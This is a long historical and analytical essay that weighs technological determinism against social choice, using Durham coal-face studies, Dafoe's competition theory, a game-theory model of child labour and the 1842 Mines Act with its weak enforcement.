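Before mechanisation, small teams of British miners typically dug coal by hand from short faces. Machinery allowed managers to work one continuous face a hundred yards long or more, a method known as longwall mining, and they divided the larger workforce by task. In 1951 Eric Trist of the Tavistock Institute, a social research centre in London, and Ken Bamforth, a former miner, published a study of the effects. They thought the change had destroyed the close bonds of the old teams, according to Talking About Organizations' *Sociotechnical Systems*.

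Trist (1981), in *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, recalled that Bamforth had also found an exception when he went back to his old colliery in South Yorkshire. Miners in the Haighmoor seam there worked in groups that swapped jobs and shifts and needed little supervision. The National Coal Board ran the newly nationalised mines, and its divisional board refused to let the research continue. The divisional board said that such groups might succeed on the short faces of the Haighmoor, but that longwall technology ruled them out.

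It was wrong, because in Durham the researchers found miners already working longwalls in this way, under what they called the composite system. *Alternative Work Organizations*, a revised extract from Trist, Higgin and colleagues' 1963 book *Organizational Choice*, compares a composite longwall with a conventional one in the same seam at a neighbouring pit. Both used the same cutting technology, and each had two 80-yard faces, one on either side of a central tunnel.

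The work followed a cycle of three shifts. Cuttermen undercut the coal with electric machines, and others cleared out the cut, drilled the face and blasted the coal loose. On the next shift, fillers shovelled it onto a conveyor belt and propped up the roof. Then pullers moved the conveyor forward, while stonemen extended and enlarged the tunnels. The coal was only about two feet thick, but grown men could work it, partly because paying stonemen to enlarge the tunnels was a normal cost of production. The Yorkshire owners of 1842 had said that making higher roadways would ruin them.

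On the conventional longwall, managers divided 38 men into 14 groups, each with its own task and its own pay. A cutterman earned money by the yard, so he didn't mind leaving some coal for the fillers to dig out. Fillers often left coal behind too, and the pullers received extra pay for clearing it. Work that one group made for another took up a quarter of all the time at the face. On the composite longwall, 41 men formed a single team and divided their pay equally. They rotated jobs by a system of their own, and those who finished a task early started on the next one.

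| | Conventional | Composite |
|---|---|---|
| Main tasks per man, on average | 1.0 | 3.6 |
| Cycles behind schedule after the filling shift | 69% | 5% |
| Output per man per shift | 3.5 tons | 5.3 tons |
| Output as a share of estimated potential | 78% | 95% |
| Absence, as a share of possible shifts | 20.0% | 8.2% |
| Absence because of accidents | 6.8% | 3.2% |
| Absence with no reason given | 4.3% | 0.4% |

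The composite men produced 51 per cent more per shift, but this exaggerates the advantage of their system. Their face had 26 inches of coal, against 21 on the other, and a more reliable haulage system. Trist and colleagues therefore estimated what each face could have produced at full efficiency: 5.6 tons for the composite face and 4.5 for the conventional one. Measured against these estimates, the composite team did about 22 per cent better. That is still a large difference, but it depends on the researchers' judgement of what each face could yield. In 1981 Trist described the comparison face as "similar in every respect" except the organisation of work, which is a stronger claim than the original figures support.

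The study also covered only one face of each kind. Trist and colleagues acknowledged this and expected that the best conventional faces would beat the weaker composite ones. They also compared two neighbouring composite longwalls in the same pit, with the same equipment and pay agreement. On one panel, the men mostly kept to a single main job, and on the other they rotated freely. The rotating team extracted 2 to 3 percentage points more of the available coal. Its absence rate was 8 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the other team. When the seam deteriorated and the work became heavier, absences of a single day doubled on the panel with fixed jobs and hardly changed on the other. This comparison was much fairer and, as one would expect, the differences were smaller than in the first.

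Pay is probably the most serious confounder in the main comparison. Men in the composite teams could earn up to 42 per cent of their pay from a shared bonus for output, so anyone who left a mess for the next shift cost himself money. Kelly (1979), in *Job redesign*, examined many attempts to reorganise work and attributed most of the gains to pay, tighter control, job cuts and better methods. Kelly thought only a minority of employees performed better because the work itself was more satisfying. The same could easily be true of Durham. The composite teams had also chosen their own members, who may have been unusually keen or good.

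These are reasons to doubt that group working caused the whole improvement. But men did work longwalls under both systems, so the machinery left a choice between them, even if the bonus explained every extra ton.

The more productive system did not take over. According to Trist, the Coal Board accepted the results but was busy closing uneconomic pits and did not want to upset its agreements with the union. In the East Midlands, groups had been working successfully with a new method of continuous mining when the regional union negotiated special pay for the men who operated the new equipment. This split the groups, and within a year or two the conventional system was back. If efficiency alone decided how people use machines, the more productive system should have replaced the conventional one.

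### Whether the alternatives could have lasted

Critics of social construction often say that its supporters study small cases at an early stage, when choices are easiest to find. The bicycle fits this description. The longwall case is small, since it involves only two coal faces, but it is not early, because British pits had already used coal-cutting machines for about fifty years. A historian of British energy could reasonably leave it out, because oil was replacing coal and many Durham pits were going to close however the men divided up the work. But the people who worked there had good reason to care how the work was divided, since a technology may leave little choice about the size of an industry and still leave a great deal of choice about how many of its workers get hurt.

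A choice can also disappear. *The Rise and Fall of Autonomous Group Working* (Allsop and Wray, 2012) argues that miners' control over their own work survived new pay systems and several generations of machinery, and ended only with full automation, which included surveillance. *Miners' identity and the changing face of the labour process* is less bleak, finding that monitoring increased but managers never gained complete control. On either account, the later miners had less freedom than the Durham teams of the 1950s. A claim about the range of choices therefore needs a date. Technological momentum tends to narrow the range as a system ages, but the range can widen again. Bicycle design had been fairly settled for most of a century when the mountain bike appeared. Klein and Kleinman report that Rosen's *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes* linked the mountain bike's constant redesign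 to the flexible production methods that emerged in the mid-1970s.

Saying that history could have gone differently means little unless the alternative could have lasted. The two composite panels in Durham ran for 20 months and lost only 12.5 of their 730 scheduled cycles, but then the seam became too poor to work. Trist describes a longer trial at the Calico Mills in Ahmedabad, India. In 1953 weavers there took up a suggestion from the Tavistock researcher A. K. Rice and made groups of workers responsible for groups of looms. The sheds with automatic looms still worked this way more than twenty years later, and still performed well. The non-automatic sheds gradually went back to the old system, as training lapsed and new managers arrived who knew little about the experiment. Other mill owners never copied the group system. When Trist asked why, the leader of the local textile union said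 that the owners did not want to share power.

The Standard Motor Company in Coventry had a similar experience. In the early 1950s it employed 12,000 people and only 70 foremen, because large gangs of workers ran most of the shop floor themselves. It paid much higher wages than its competitors, had lower unit costs and increased its market share. Managers turned against the system later, after the firm had become part of British Leyland.

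A determinist might conclude from these cases that if employers usually end group working once they can, people cannot sustain it wherever employers have that power, and who holds power is one of the conditions in C. This is correct, but it makes the employers responsible for the narrow range, not the looms or the coal cutters. It also leaves open what would have happened if efficiency had mattered more. The Coal Board could pass up a large gain in output per man because it owned nearly every mine in Britain. No rival colliery could adopt composite working and undersell it, whereas a private owner in 1842 had no such protection from competitors.

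## How competition narrows the range of choices

Unlike the Coal Board, most organisations in history have had rivals, and Allan Dafoe built the best available defence of technological determinism on that fact. He accepts that people choose how to use a technology, but argues that groups that choose weaker arrangements tend to lose out to groups that choose stronger ones, and that many others adopt the stronger arrangements because they fear losing. He calls this theory military–economic adaptationism.

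### Dafoe's mechanism

Lynn White had written that a new device merely opens a door. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe replied that it is military and economic competition "that forces us through". The process he described has roughly four steps:

1. A new technology appears, and each group is free to use it, adapt it or ignore it.
2. One group uses it in a way that brings more wealth or military strength.
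3. That group's rivals come under pressure. They can copy it, or they can refuse and gradually lose resources to it.
4. After a long time, most of the groups that remain have adopted the arrangement, whatever they first thought of it.

Competition can produce a result that nobody wants. Dafoe argued that history is not just the sum of what everyone is trying to achieve, because a system can counteract people's efforts. If a mine owner dismisses twenty children out of conscience, a nearby pit may take his customers and hire them. The owner would then have made a sacrifice without reducing the number of children working underground.

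The mechanism can work without groups collapsing very often. Aircraft designers can find a good wing by testing models in a wind tunnel instead of building one aeroplane after another and watching them crash. Dafoe borrows the term "vicarious selection" from the history of aviation for this kind of testing. Similarly, a government may reform its army after imagining what a stronger neighbour could do to it.

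This makes the theory more realistic but harder to test. One government may build railways because it fears invasion, and another because its ministers want national greatness. Only the first case fits the theory, but the two can look identical from outside. Dafoe acknowledged this methodological problem.

Bertram had already proposed a similar mechanism in *International Competition in Historical Materialism*, as part of a theory of history derived from Marx. Bertram argued that societies live among rivals, and that better technology makes a society more likely to survive conflict with them. Because the claim is about likelihood, a few societies surviving with poor technology would not refute it, but a large number would.

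Samuel Bagg, a political scientist, thinks Darwinian principles quite likely apply to societies in some form, but denies that social scientists must therefore make large changes to how they work. For example, a historian who knows that competition eliminated half the pits in a mining district may still have to find out whether the survivors had better machines, cheaper labour or a canal nearby.

### Scale, time and rivalry

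Dafoe's mechanism should be strongest on a large scale, over long periods and where rivalry is intense. Two people can build something strange if they want to, but to spread it across a country they need money and must avoid making powerful enemies, so economic competition starts to matter. Whole societies have usually faced military competition too, since even a century of peace tended to end. In his thesis, Dafoe put the natural environment above both economic and military competition, because a society that defeats its neighbours may still ruin the land it lives on.

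He compares historians who study only small events to scientists who explain waves by wind and thrown stones and dismiss a colleague for noticing that the sea also rises and falls with the moon. The colleague is right about the tides even before anyone can explain them, which is a good reason to take large patterns in history seriously. But tide tables can predict high water days in advance, and no theory of history can predict events nearly as well.

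Dafoe's main example is Japan. By his account, its Tokugawa rulers restricted gun-making so tightly that the country lost the skill for roughly two hundred years. In 1853 Commodore Perry arrived from the United States with steamships and cannon to demand trade, and after about fifteen years of upheaval Japan set out to modernise. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, pointed out that the sea had protected Japan and that a country on the Asian steppe would have had much less freedom. Japan could keep its restrictions only as long as stronger powers left it alone. They still lasted for several generations, so competition can still leave a great deal of choice within one person's lifetime.

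Wiblin also doubted that Britain, which has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, designs its cities or sets its housing policy out of fear of invasion. Dafoe agreed that military competition has declined a lot, but thought that warnings about national security still push governments into reform. He cited Hughes's account of British electricity, in which local power stations suited a country that valued local control until staying small became too expensive and Britain moved to a national grid. Dafoe linked this change to the Second World War. But in 1926, during peacetime, Parliament had set up the body that built the grid, largely to make electricity cheaper, so the case is better evidence of economic than of military pressure.

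Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, argue that rivalry between states affects how fast they adopt technology. States get most of their technology from abroad, and leaders do more to speed its adoption when they fear attack or coercion. If this is right, competition helps explain why technologies spread. It explains less about how people use them, because two governments that fear attack could both build railways and run them very differently.

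The blogger criticalmaas warns in *No True Scotland* that arguments from competition are prone to survivorship bias. If historians call an arrangement powerful only because the societies that had it survived, then "powerful arrangements survive" is true by definition. Testing the claim properly requires identifying the advantage before looking at who won. Some contests also count against the theory, and criticalmaas mentions Bronze Age states that fell to the Sea Peoples, who lacked much of those states' technology.

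### Heilbroner's force field

Heilbroner made a related argument that did not depend on war in a second essay, written for the 1994 collection that also contained Bimber's definitions. He argued that under capitalism an "economic force field" guides how people apply a technology and its consequences. In a passage that criticalmaas quotes, he wrote that this force makes the path of technical change much easier to describe in nineteenth-century America than in ancient China or Rome.

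A magnet roughly illustrates what he meant. Iron filings point in every direction until somebody puts a magnet under them, and then they line up. The desire for profit has a similar effect in a market economy. If nearly every mill owner wants to make more money, a machine that halves the cost of spinning will have fairly predictable results. Owners will buy it, yarn will get cheaper and hand spinners will lose their work. A medieval abbot who was less interested in profit might have ignored the same machine.

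This can happen without private ownership, as long as most of the people making decisions respond to the same incentive. In his first essay, Heilbroner expected technology to have the same impersonal force in a socialist economy whose planners tried to maximise production or minimise costs. The force is weaker where decision-makers care more about rank, religion or a quiet life.

Brian Martin, who reviewed the collection, saw Heilbroner's second essay as a retreat towards soft determinism, the view that technology and society affect each other. The change was small, because Heilbroner had already recommended soft determinism in 1967.

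Other contributors showed how much the older cases vary. According to Martin, Peter Perdue used Chinese, medieval European and Russian farming to argue that no single factor, including technology, could explain how agriculture changed. Richard Bulliet described social barriers that kept block printing, horse harnesses and wheeled vehicles out of mainstream use in Islamic countries. The wheel may be a poor example of a society resisting an efficient technology, however, because Bulliet had argued in an earlier book that pack camels were cheaper than carts in much of the Middle East. If so, people there did without wheels because of cost.

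### Two mine owners

An invented example shows how competition can take away a choice that both competitors would like to make. Firth and Holroyd own neighbouring pits and sell coal in the same town. Each has to decide whether to employ children. Their yearly profits, in hundreds of pounds, depend on what both of them do:

| | Holroyd employs no children | Holroyd employs children |
|---|---|---|
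| Firth employs no children | Firth 6, Holroyd 6 | Firth 2, Holroyd 8 |
| Firth employs children | Firth 8, Holroyd 2 | Firth 4, Holroyd 4 |

If only one of two mine owners employs children, he can undercut his rival and take most of the rival's customers. If both employ them, the price of coal falls and the buyers get most of the benefit.

If Holroyd employs no children, Firth earns 8 by employing them and 6 by not employing them. If Holroyd employs children, Firth earns 4 by doing the same and 2 by refusing. Firth therefore earns 2 more by employing children whatever Holroyd does, and Holroyd is in the same position. So both employ children and earn 4 each, although both would prefer that neither did and each earned 6. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

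Now suppose that a pit needs a profit of at least 3 to stay open. If Firth refuses to employ children while Holroyd keeps employing them, Firth will go out of business and Holroyd may buy Firth's pit. This is a small example of Dafoe's mechanism. A visitor ten years later would find children in every working pit and might easily conclude that nobody could mine coal without them.

The example depends on both owners preferring that neither employed children. Many owners who fought the 1842 bill clearly did not expect to be better off under it. An owner with a very thin seam might earn 4 if everyone used children and only 1 if nobody did, so he would lose money under a ban and have no reason to want an agreement. The table also covers only the owners. Buyers would pay more for coal if neither pit employed children, and some families would lose a child's wages, at least at first.

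### What a common rule changes

Suppose Parliament forbids both owners to employ children and sets a fine of F. If inspectors catch an offender in a given year with probability p, then breaking the law costs pF a year on average. Firth's choices become:

- **If Holroyd obeys**, Firth earns 6 by obeying and 8 − pF by breaking the law.
- **If Holroyd breaks the law**, Firth earns 2 by obeying and 4 − pF by breaking it.

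Obeying is better in both cases once pF is greater than 2. The same is true for Holroyd, so both owners stop employing children. Each then earns 6 instead of 4, and neither pays a fine.

If inspection is weak, the fine has to be very large. With a 5 per cent chance of catching an offender, p is 0.05 and F must be more than 40, which is five times the most either owner could earn in a year. Such a fine might not work, because an owner cannot pay more than he has. If Firth would go bankrupt after paying 8, a fine of 40 deters him no more than a fine of 8, and inspectors would need to catch more than a quarter of offenders to deter him. Enforcement was a serious problem for the real Act of 1842, which left one inspector to cover the whole country.

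In these calculations, the owners care only about their average profit. A smaller fine would deter an owner who also disliked breaking the law or feared what the neighbours would think.

### When assurance is enough

A small change to the figures makes the problem much easier. Suppose that buyers dislike coal dug by children and will avoid it if they can buy other coal. If only one owner employs children, that owner now loses customers and earns 5 instead of 8. The other figures stay the same, because buyers have no alternative when both pits employ children.

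If Holroyd employs no children, Firth now does better by employing none either, since 6 is more than 5. If Holroyd employs them, Firth still does better by employing them too, since 4 is more than 2. There are two stable outcomes, one with children in both pits and one with children in neither. In each, an owner who changed course alone would earn less.

In this case, Firth needs to be confident that Holroyd will abstain. If Firth thinks Holroyd will abstain with probability q, abstaining brings Firth 6q + 2(1 − q) on average and employing children brings him 5q + 4(1 − q), so abstaining is better when q is more than two-thirds. A public promise might give him that much confidence, especially if each owner let the other's foreman walk through his pit. The owners could then reach the better outcome without a fine.

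A temporary law could also end child labour in both pits. Once both had stopped employing children, neither owner would want to start again, even if Parliament repealed the ban. With the original figures, though, both would go back to employing them as soon as the inspectors left.

### From "no one alone" to "not all together"

In both versions, an owner who gives up child labour while his rival keeps it does badly, but the two owners may still be able to give it up together. Similarly, a football supporter who sits down while everyone in front is standing can't see the match, but if the whole stand sat down, everyone could see it.

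The notation R(T, C) helps show where the mistake lies. For Firth, the conditions C include what Holroyd is doing, and Firth's range may then contain only child labour. For the two owners together, Holroyd's behaviour is part of the choice rather than a fixed condition, so their joint range may also include mining without children. Even strong evidence that an owner who gave up child labour alone would be ruined concerns only Firth's individual range.

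Competitors may still be unable to abstain together, but anyone who claims this needs separate evidence that the competitors could not make an agreement or could not keep one.

### The determinist's reply

A determinist can offer such evidence. First, a rule may not reach every rival. Suppose pF is 3, but Holroyd's pit lies across a border where the law does not apply, and he goes on employing children. Firth now earns 2 by obeying the law and 1 by breaking it, so he obeys, and is worse off than he was before Parliament acted. If he must earn 3 to keep his pit open, it closes, and the town buys all its coal from Holroyd's pit, where children still work.

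The determinist is right about this case unless the rule can reach Holroyd. A duty that cost him more than 2 for employing children would do so, if he needed to sell his coal in Firth's country. Distance also matters because coal is heavy and expensive to move, so a pit five hundred miles away is much less of a threat than one just over the border.

Cheating is a problem even among rivals the rule covers. Without a law, Firth and Holroyd might keep a private bargain because they expect to compete for many years. With the original figures, Firth would gain 2 in the first year by breaking it, then lose 2 in every later year once Holroyd retaliated, which a patient owner would not think worthwhile. But if Holroyd took five years to notice, Firth would gain 10 first, and might well decide to cheat. Suspicion can do damage even when nobody cheats. In the version with fussy buyers, each owner will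 employ children if he thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the other is doing so. The determinist's case is therefore stronger the longer people can hide a breach.

The gain from breaking a rule can also grow. Suppose a new method of mining, which only children can carry out, increases the lone employer's profit from 8 to 16. An average penalty of 3 was enough before, but now, if Holroyd obeys, Firth earns 13 by breaking the law and 6 by keeping it. Parliament would have to raise pF above 10 to make both owners obey, which means a fine of more than 200 if the chance of detection is 5 per cent. If the first owner to use the method could drive the other out for good, a higher fine might come too late, and models of rivalry between AI developers have to allow for the same possibility. A rule can keep working as the gain from breaking it grows if the authorities strengthen it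 in time, so the determinist also has to show that they would be too slow or too weak.

Dafoe thinks competition could be controlled. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he described global coordination as almost a necessary and sufficient condition for using AI well, because a coordinated world could deploy it only as far as was safe. He also said that countries handle climate change and pandemics badly because they fail to coordinate. His mechanism explains why a country that holds back alone may suffer badly for it. Whether countries could hold back together depends on how many of them an agreement would have to cover, how easily they could detect cheating, and how much a cheat would have gained by then.

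## Children in British coal mines and the Act of 1842

The Act of 1842 gave coal owners the kind of common rule that Firth and Holroyd lacked, but real owners differed from each other more than those two did. Some had seams six feet thick, with plenty of room for ponies, while others had two-foot seams and relied on small children to drag the coal out.

### Doors and low roads

Coal seams give off methane, which can explode when it meets a flame. Many miners worked by candlelight, so collieries had to keep fresh air moving through the workings. Air takes the easiest route, so managers steered it by walling up some passages and hanging doors in others where wagons had to get through. The trapper sat in a hole beside a door, listened for wagons and made sure the door closed after them.

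Kirby (1995), in *Aspects of the employment of children in the British coal-mining industry*, found that hardly anyone was employed to open doors in the pits in the eighteenth century. The job became common as owners opened deeper and more extensive pits, especially in the north-east. John Kennedy, who investigated Lancashire for the Children's Employment Commission, could not see why colliers didn't open the doors themselves, as they would at home. According to Kirby, the wagons moved fast, and stopping at every door would have slowed the whole pit. Someone therefore had to work the doors, but that person did not have to be small. Managers gave the work to children because it took almost no strength.

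A collier could lie on his side for hours to cut coal in a two-foot seam, but the hurrier who moved the coal had to travel back and forth between the face and the main road or the shaft. In a passage that low, even a child had to crawl. Many hurriers wore a belt round the waist, chained to a sledge or tub. According to Kirby, they needed this harness only where the seam was steep or the owner had laid no rails.

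Making a road four feet high in a two-foot seam meant removing two feet of rock along its whole length. The rock could not be sold, so many owners left the road low and employed people small enough to work in it. Thin seams were normal in some coalfields. In Shropshire in 1841, 63 of the 96 seams that Kirby lists were less than three feet thick.

In most districts, colliers rather than mine owners hired the hurriers. A collier was paid for the coal that reached the shaft, and he usually employed his own children or younger brothers to move it there. Owners hired all the children directly only in the north-east. Elsewhere the family kept the child's earnings, while the owner saved the cost of cutting rock.

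### Ages, hours and seams

Kirby cites the historian John Benson's estimate that about 5,000 children between five and ten worked underground in 1841. According to Museum Wales, the Commission concluded that children ordinarily started at eight to nine, though some went down at four or five. When trade was good, their regular shift was rarely shorter than eleven hours and more often twelve. In one district it was generally fourteen or more. In the less mechanised coalfields, children worked much longer hours than the men, because colliers cut coal faster than the children could move it.

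The northern owners disputed parts of this. They said in a statement in Hansard that most trappers were rarely in the pit for more than ten hours, and that most collieries had so many boys for the job that each averaged barely three days a week. But Kirby cites pay records from Heaton, a colliery on Tyneside, where trappers had worked nine days out of every eleven. The Commission had also compared trapping to solitary confinement, and the owners replied that somebody came through each door every few minutes. Kirby agrees that trappers were seldom alone for long, because managers put doors only on busy routes.

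Kirby also calculated the average age at which male witnesses to the Commission had started work:

| District | Ventilation | Moving coal |
|---|---|---|
| North-east England | 8.4 | 10.6 |
| South Wales | 7.6 | 8.9 |
| East Scotland | 8.5 | 8.8 |
| Midlands | 8.1 | 8.4 |
| Yorkshire | 7.7 | 8.2 |
| North-west England | 6.3 | 7.3 |

These averages may be too low, because the Commission's investigators went looking for abuses, but the differences between districts are probably real. Seams in the north-east were usually four to five feet thick, so ponies and older boys could move the coal. Yorkshire and Lancashire both had many thin seams and little machinery. Yet boys in the north-western coalfield, which was mostly in Lancashire, started hauling about a year earlier than boys in Yorkshire, so local custom or poverty probably mattered as well as seam thickness.

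Returns from employers at 77 pits in west Yorkshire allow a closer comparison. Kirby used them to work out what share of the male workforce belonged to each age group:

| Height of seam, up to | Under 10 | 10–12 | 13–17 | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 inches | 7% | 23% | 33% | 36% |
| 24 inches | 22% | 25% | 18% | 35% |
| 36 inches | 5% | 17% | 31% | 47% |
| 48 inches | 4% | 9% | 20% | 67% |
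| 72 inches | 1% | 13% | 20% | 66% |

Although pits with thin seams tended to employ younger workers, those with 18-inch seams employed a much smaller share of children under ten than those with two-foot seams, and used more teenagers instead. This may be because hardly anyone can drag a tub through an 18-inch passage, so the owners had to cut some rock whatever their workers' age. The pits may also have differed in other ways, such as how steep they were. Even so, two-foot seams probably did not physically require children under ten, since pits with thinner seams in the same district employed few of them.

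Some collieries had stopped employing the youngest children before the Act. The Bridgewater collieries in Lancashire barred boys under ten, Heesom reports, and Kennedy thought that feeling against employing very young children was spreading quickly in the district. The Bridgewater trustees later tried to raise the minimum age to twelve. At Dixon Green, one of their pits, they had to abandon the plan because the men, though evidently able to do the boys' work, resented doing it.

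### Huskar and the Commission

During a violent thunderstorm in July 1838, children tried to leave the Huskar colliery at Silkstone, near Barnsley, by a sloping passage that also ventilated the mine. A stream overflowed into the passage and drowned 26 of them, 11 girls and 15 boys.

The Commission began its work in 1840, after Lord Ashley had proposed it in the Commons. Popular accounts often say instead that Queen Victoria responded by ordering an inquiry and that Ashley led it. According to the Earl of Devon's speech in Hansard, the government chose the four commissioners without a recommendation from Ashley. They were the economist Thomas Tooke, the physician Thomas Southwood Smith, and the factory inspectors Leonard Horner and Robert Saunders. But they were hardly neutral. Heesom notes that Ashley counted Horner and Saunders among his warm supporters.

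The commissioners sent a questionnaire about women and children to every mine owner they could find, but many owners never returned it. They also sent sub-commissioners, mostly young London barristers, to question owners, doctors, colliers and children in person. The report appeared in May 1842, with about 2,000 pages of evidence and some drawings.

The commissioners concluded in their report that a well-ventilated pit with reasonably high passages was healthier than many workplaces above ground. They thought that pushing tubs of coal could be good exercise, and blamed the injuries it caused mainly on how young the children started and how long they worked. Except in mines where the passages were only high enough to crawl through, they objected to how owners and colliers used children rather than to the technology.

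Some of the evidence was poor. The Duke of Wellington complained in the Lords that the sub-commissioners had no power to put witnesses on oath. One well-known drawing showed a woman winding two half-naked children up a shaft by hand. Kirby estimates that the children would have weighed more than twelve stone together, and doubts that one woman could have lifted them 150 feet. The sub-commissioners also varied in what they noticed. William Wood took evidence from 100 witnesses in west Yorkshire and did not mention nakedness underground, but Samuel Scriven, who replaced him when Wood fell ill, wrote about it constantly.

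None of this much weakens the evidence about age. The west Yorkshire figures came from employers, who had no reason to exaggerate how many small children worked in their pits. According to Heesom, the commissioners found owners and agents there extremely reluctant to admit that children started even at seven, so the true figures may well have been worse.

### The owners' arguments

Opponents of the bill argued mainly that thin seams would close, that boys had to start young, that families needed the money, and that competitors would gain.

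The claim about thin seams was nearly always about cost. In a petition recorded in Hansard, coal owners in Bradford called a minimum age of ten much too high. Ainsworth told the Home Secretary that even a compromise at ten would stop his colliery. But according to Kirby, the Yorkshire owners' association was willing to accept a minimum of eight. By the time the bill reached the Lords, the dispute with these owners was largely over boys of eight and nine.

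Ashley had originally proposed a minimum age of thirteen, and the owners had a much better case against that. In west Yorkshire's two-foot seams, a limit of ten affected 22 per cent of the male workforce, but a limit of thirteen would have affected 47 per cent. In seams of about four feet, the figures were 4 and 13 per cent. Kirby thinks that a minimum of thirteen would probably have stopped a great deal of British coal production. If so, many pits in 1842 did not have the option of mining without boys under thirteen, although this was normal by the early twentieth century.

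Some people argued that men were physically unsuited to the boys' work. T. E. Forster, president of the mining engineers' institute in the north of England, told a parliamentary committee in 1866 that men who did it would "get killed by the work". He may have been right about grown men in low roads. But an owner who could no longer employ nine-year-olds could hire boys of twelve or fifteen, as the owners of the 18-inch seams already did.

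The argument that boys had to start young to learn mining was at least partly about recruitment. One speaker in the Commons, recorded in Hansard, called mining an art of great difficulty, which boys would never practise well unless they started early. John Buddle, the leading colliery manager of the north-east, thought that boys who had not begun by thirteen or fourteen would never become colliers. But his reasons explain why a boy might not want to be a collier, rather than why he couldn't learn. He complained that late starters picked up "habits of idleness", and described fathers who saw that a son of that age could write well, thought it a shame to send him down the pit, and tried to find him a job as a clerk.

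Buddle's prediction did not come true. According to Kirby, mining employed 4.3 per cent of working men in 1841 and 8.1 per cent by the end of the century, when the legal minimum age for boys in the pits was at least twelve. The number of miners peaked in about 1920, by which time the minimum age was fourteen.

Families needed the money, and some would have sent their children down even younger. The manager of South Hetton colliery in Durham said that parents pressed him to take boys under eight and sometimes threatened to leave if he refused. In Stirlingshire, colliers had gone on strike when an owner tried to exclude children under twelve. Devon replied in the Lords that an older boy would fill each vacancy and bring his wages home to a neighbouring family. This was a fair answer for the village as a whole, but it did not help a widow whose only son was nine. Women suffered more. Heesom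 cites a list of ten Scottish collieries that together dismissed about 1,000 women, many with relatives to support. The loss of wages was a serious argument against a sudden ban, but it concerned families' income rather than how coal could be mined.

The claim about competitors had a good deal of truth, because some owners had thicker seams than others and no rule could change that. Railways were also bringing isolated coalfields into competition with one another. Owners with thick seams had less use for small children, and the agent for the Pease collieries in Durham said he often lost money by employing them. The pattern of protest fits this. The Lords received 160 petitions about the bill. Of these, 116 opposed regulating children's labour, and 105 of the 160 came from the West Riding of Yorkshire.

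### The bargain and the Act

The northern owners sent Buddle to London in June 1842 to get the minimum age reduced from thirteen to ten. Ashley agreed, provided that boys between ten and thirteen worked only six hours a day or three days a week. A meeting of northern MPs and others settled on alternate days, and the Commons passed the bill in that form. But Buddle had not consulted the owners' committee in Newcastle. The committee accepted the age of ten but rejected the shorter week as impractical, and Ashley felt betrayed.

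The Lords then removed the restriction to alternate days. Devon, who was steering the bill, said he lacked the evidence to be confident that the restriction would do no harm. Lord Hatherton, who spoke for the Staffordshire owners, said miners often worked only two or three days a week when trade was bad, and would not work more than four when it was good. The bill had required men of twenty-one to operate the winding engines that lowered people into the pit, and Devon proposed to allow boys of fifteen to do so. Londonderry wanted boys to start work at eight, but the Lords kept the minimum age of ten.

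Londonderry unintentionally helped the bill's supporters by pointing out that it let inspectors enter a mine but did not oblige the owner to lower them into it. He said he would tell any inspector to find his own way down and stay there. Supporters agreed that the omission was a defect, and Hansard records a proposal to make owners provide the means of inspection. The final Act included such a duty. But Londonderry and Buddle got the duty to report on the condition of the mine itself removed. Under the Act, inspectors were to report only on the people working there and whether the owner was obeying the law.

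The bill became law on 10 August 1842, though some popular accounts give a date in 1843. According to UK Parliament's text, its main provisions were:

- **Women and girls.** Owners could take on no more females underground. Those under eighteen had to leave within three months, and the rest by 1 March 1843.
- **Boys.** From 1 March 1843, no boy under ten could work underground, unless he had been nine and already employed there when the Act passed.
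- **Apprentices.** Nobody could bind a child under ten as a mining apprentice, or bind anyone for more than eight years.
- **Penalties.** An offender had to pay between £5 and £10 for each person illegally employed.

The Act left work above ground alone, and women went on sorting coal at the pit mouth for generations.

### One inspector for the whole country

In December 1843 the government appointed Hugh Seymour Tremenheere to enforce the Act. He wrote to owners before he visited them. He refused to send anyone underground to look for children, because two men who had tried on their own initiative had nearly been killed. In 1849 he told a committee of the Lords that he inspected mines from the outside and had "never been in a mine at all."

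Tremenheere relied on informers who watched the pit mouth, but a boy's age was hard to prove. England had registered births only since 1837, so no English boy near the age limit in 1843 had a birth certificate. It was also unclear whom to punish. In 1846 magistrates in Halifax ruled that a colliery owner was not responsible for an under-age boy in his pit, and in a second case they fined the underground steward £5 instead. Magistrates at Chorley in Lancashire excused the owner of another pit because he had not known about the offence. About four years later an explosion there killed several people, including boys of nine and seven.

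Some employers seem to have treated the fines as a business expense. In March 1843 William Peace, a colliery agent near Wigan, had heard that one firm was deducting fourpence a week from the wages of the women it illegally employed, to build a fund for fines. At that rate, thirty women could have paid a £5 fine in ten weeks. Peace said nobody informed on such firms because the women and their parents wanted the wages and the masters wanted the labour.

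Even a badly enforced law could lower the wages of the people it was supposed to protect. A few years after the Act passed, Edward Binney, a geologist who had campaigned for it, met a woman coming out of a pit near Wigan. She had earned 11 shillings a week before the ban and now earned 8, because she could work only in secret. Her lower wage gave her employer another reason to keep her.

Compliance was much better in the north-east. Boys had fewer openings there and parents competed for them, so a family whose son was too young to work would complain if a neighbour's son started work under age. In the West Riding, Tremenheere found in 1845 that pits with seams of 18 to 30 inches were lax about boys under ten, and the owners of these pits had the most reason to break the law.

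Parliament improved inspection slowly. An Act of 1850, which UK Parliament describes as a response to frequent accidents, provided for inspectors of coal mines. The government appointed four at first, and by 1853 there were six, each responsible for about 384 collieries. As late as 1866, the inspector for Lancashire said he would enforce the 1842 Act only if an owner had knowingly employed an under-age child, or if such a child had been killed underground.

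### From ten to fourteen

The minimum age rose to twelve in 1860, but boys of ten and eleven could still work underground if they could read and write or were attending school. Kirby reports that Parliament tried again to exclude them in 1872, but allowed an exception for mines where the Home Secretary considered their work necessary "by reason of the thinness of the seams". The exception partly accepted an argument that the owners of thin seams had first made thirty years earlier.

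The UK Parliament's *Coal Mines Regulation Act, 1887*, banned boys under twelve from working underground, with no exception for thin seams. It limited older boys to ten hours a day underground and 54 hours a week. Parliament raised the minimum age to thirteen in 1900, 58 years after Ashley proposed it, and to fourteen in 1911.

### Ponies, rails and the thin seams

No single invention replaced the children. Slightly older boys could take over most of the work at the ventilation doors. Of 235 trappers (door-keepers) in fourteen south Durham collieries in 1841, 72 per cent were already ten or over. Some pits tried automatic doors. The manager at Seghill in Northumberland hung them slightly off vertical so that a wagon could push through from either side and the door would swing shut behind it. These doors broke easily, and one collier told an inquiry in 1847 that waking a sleeping boy was easier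 than repairing a fallen door.

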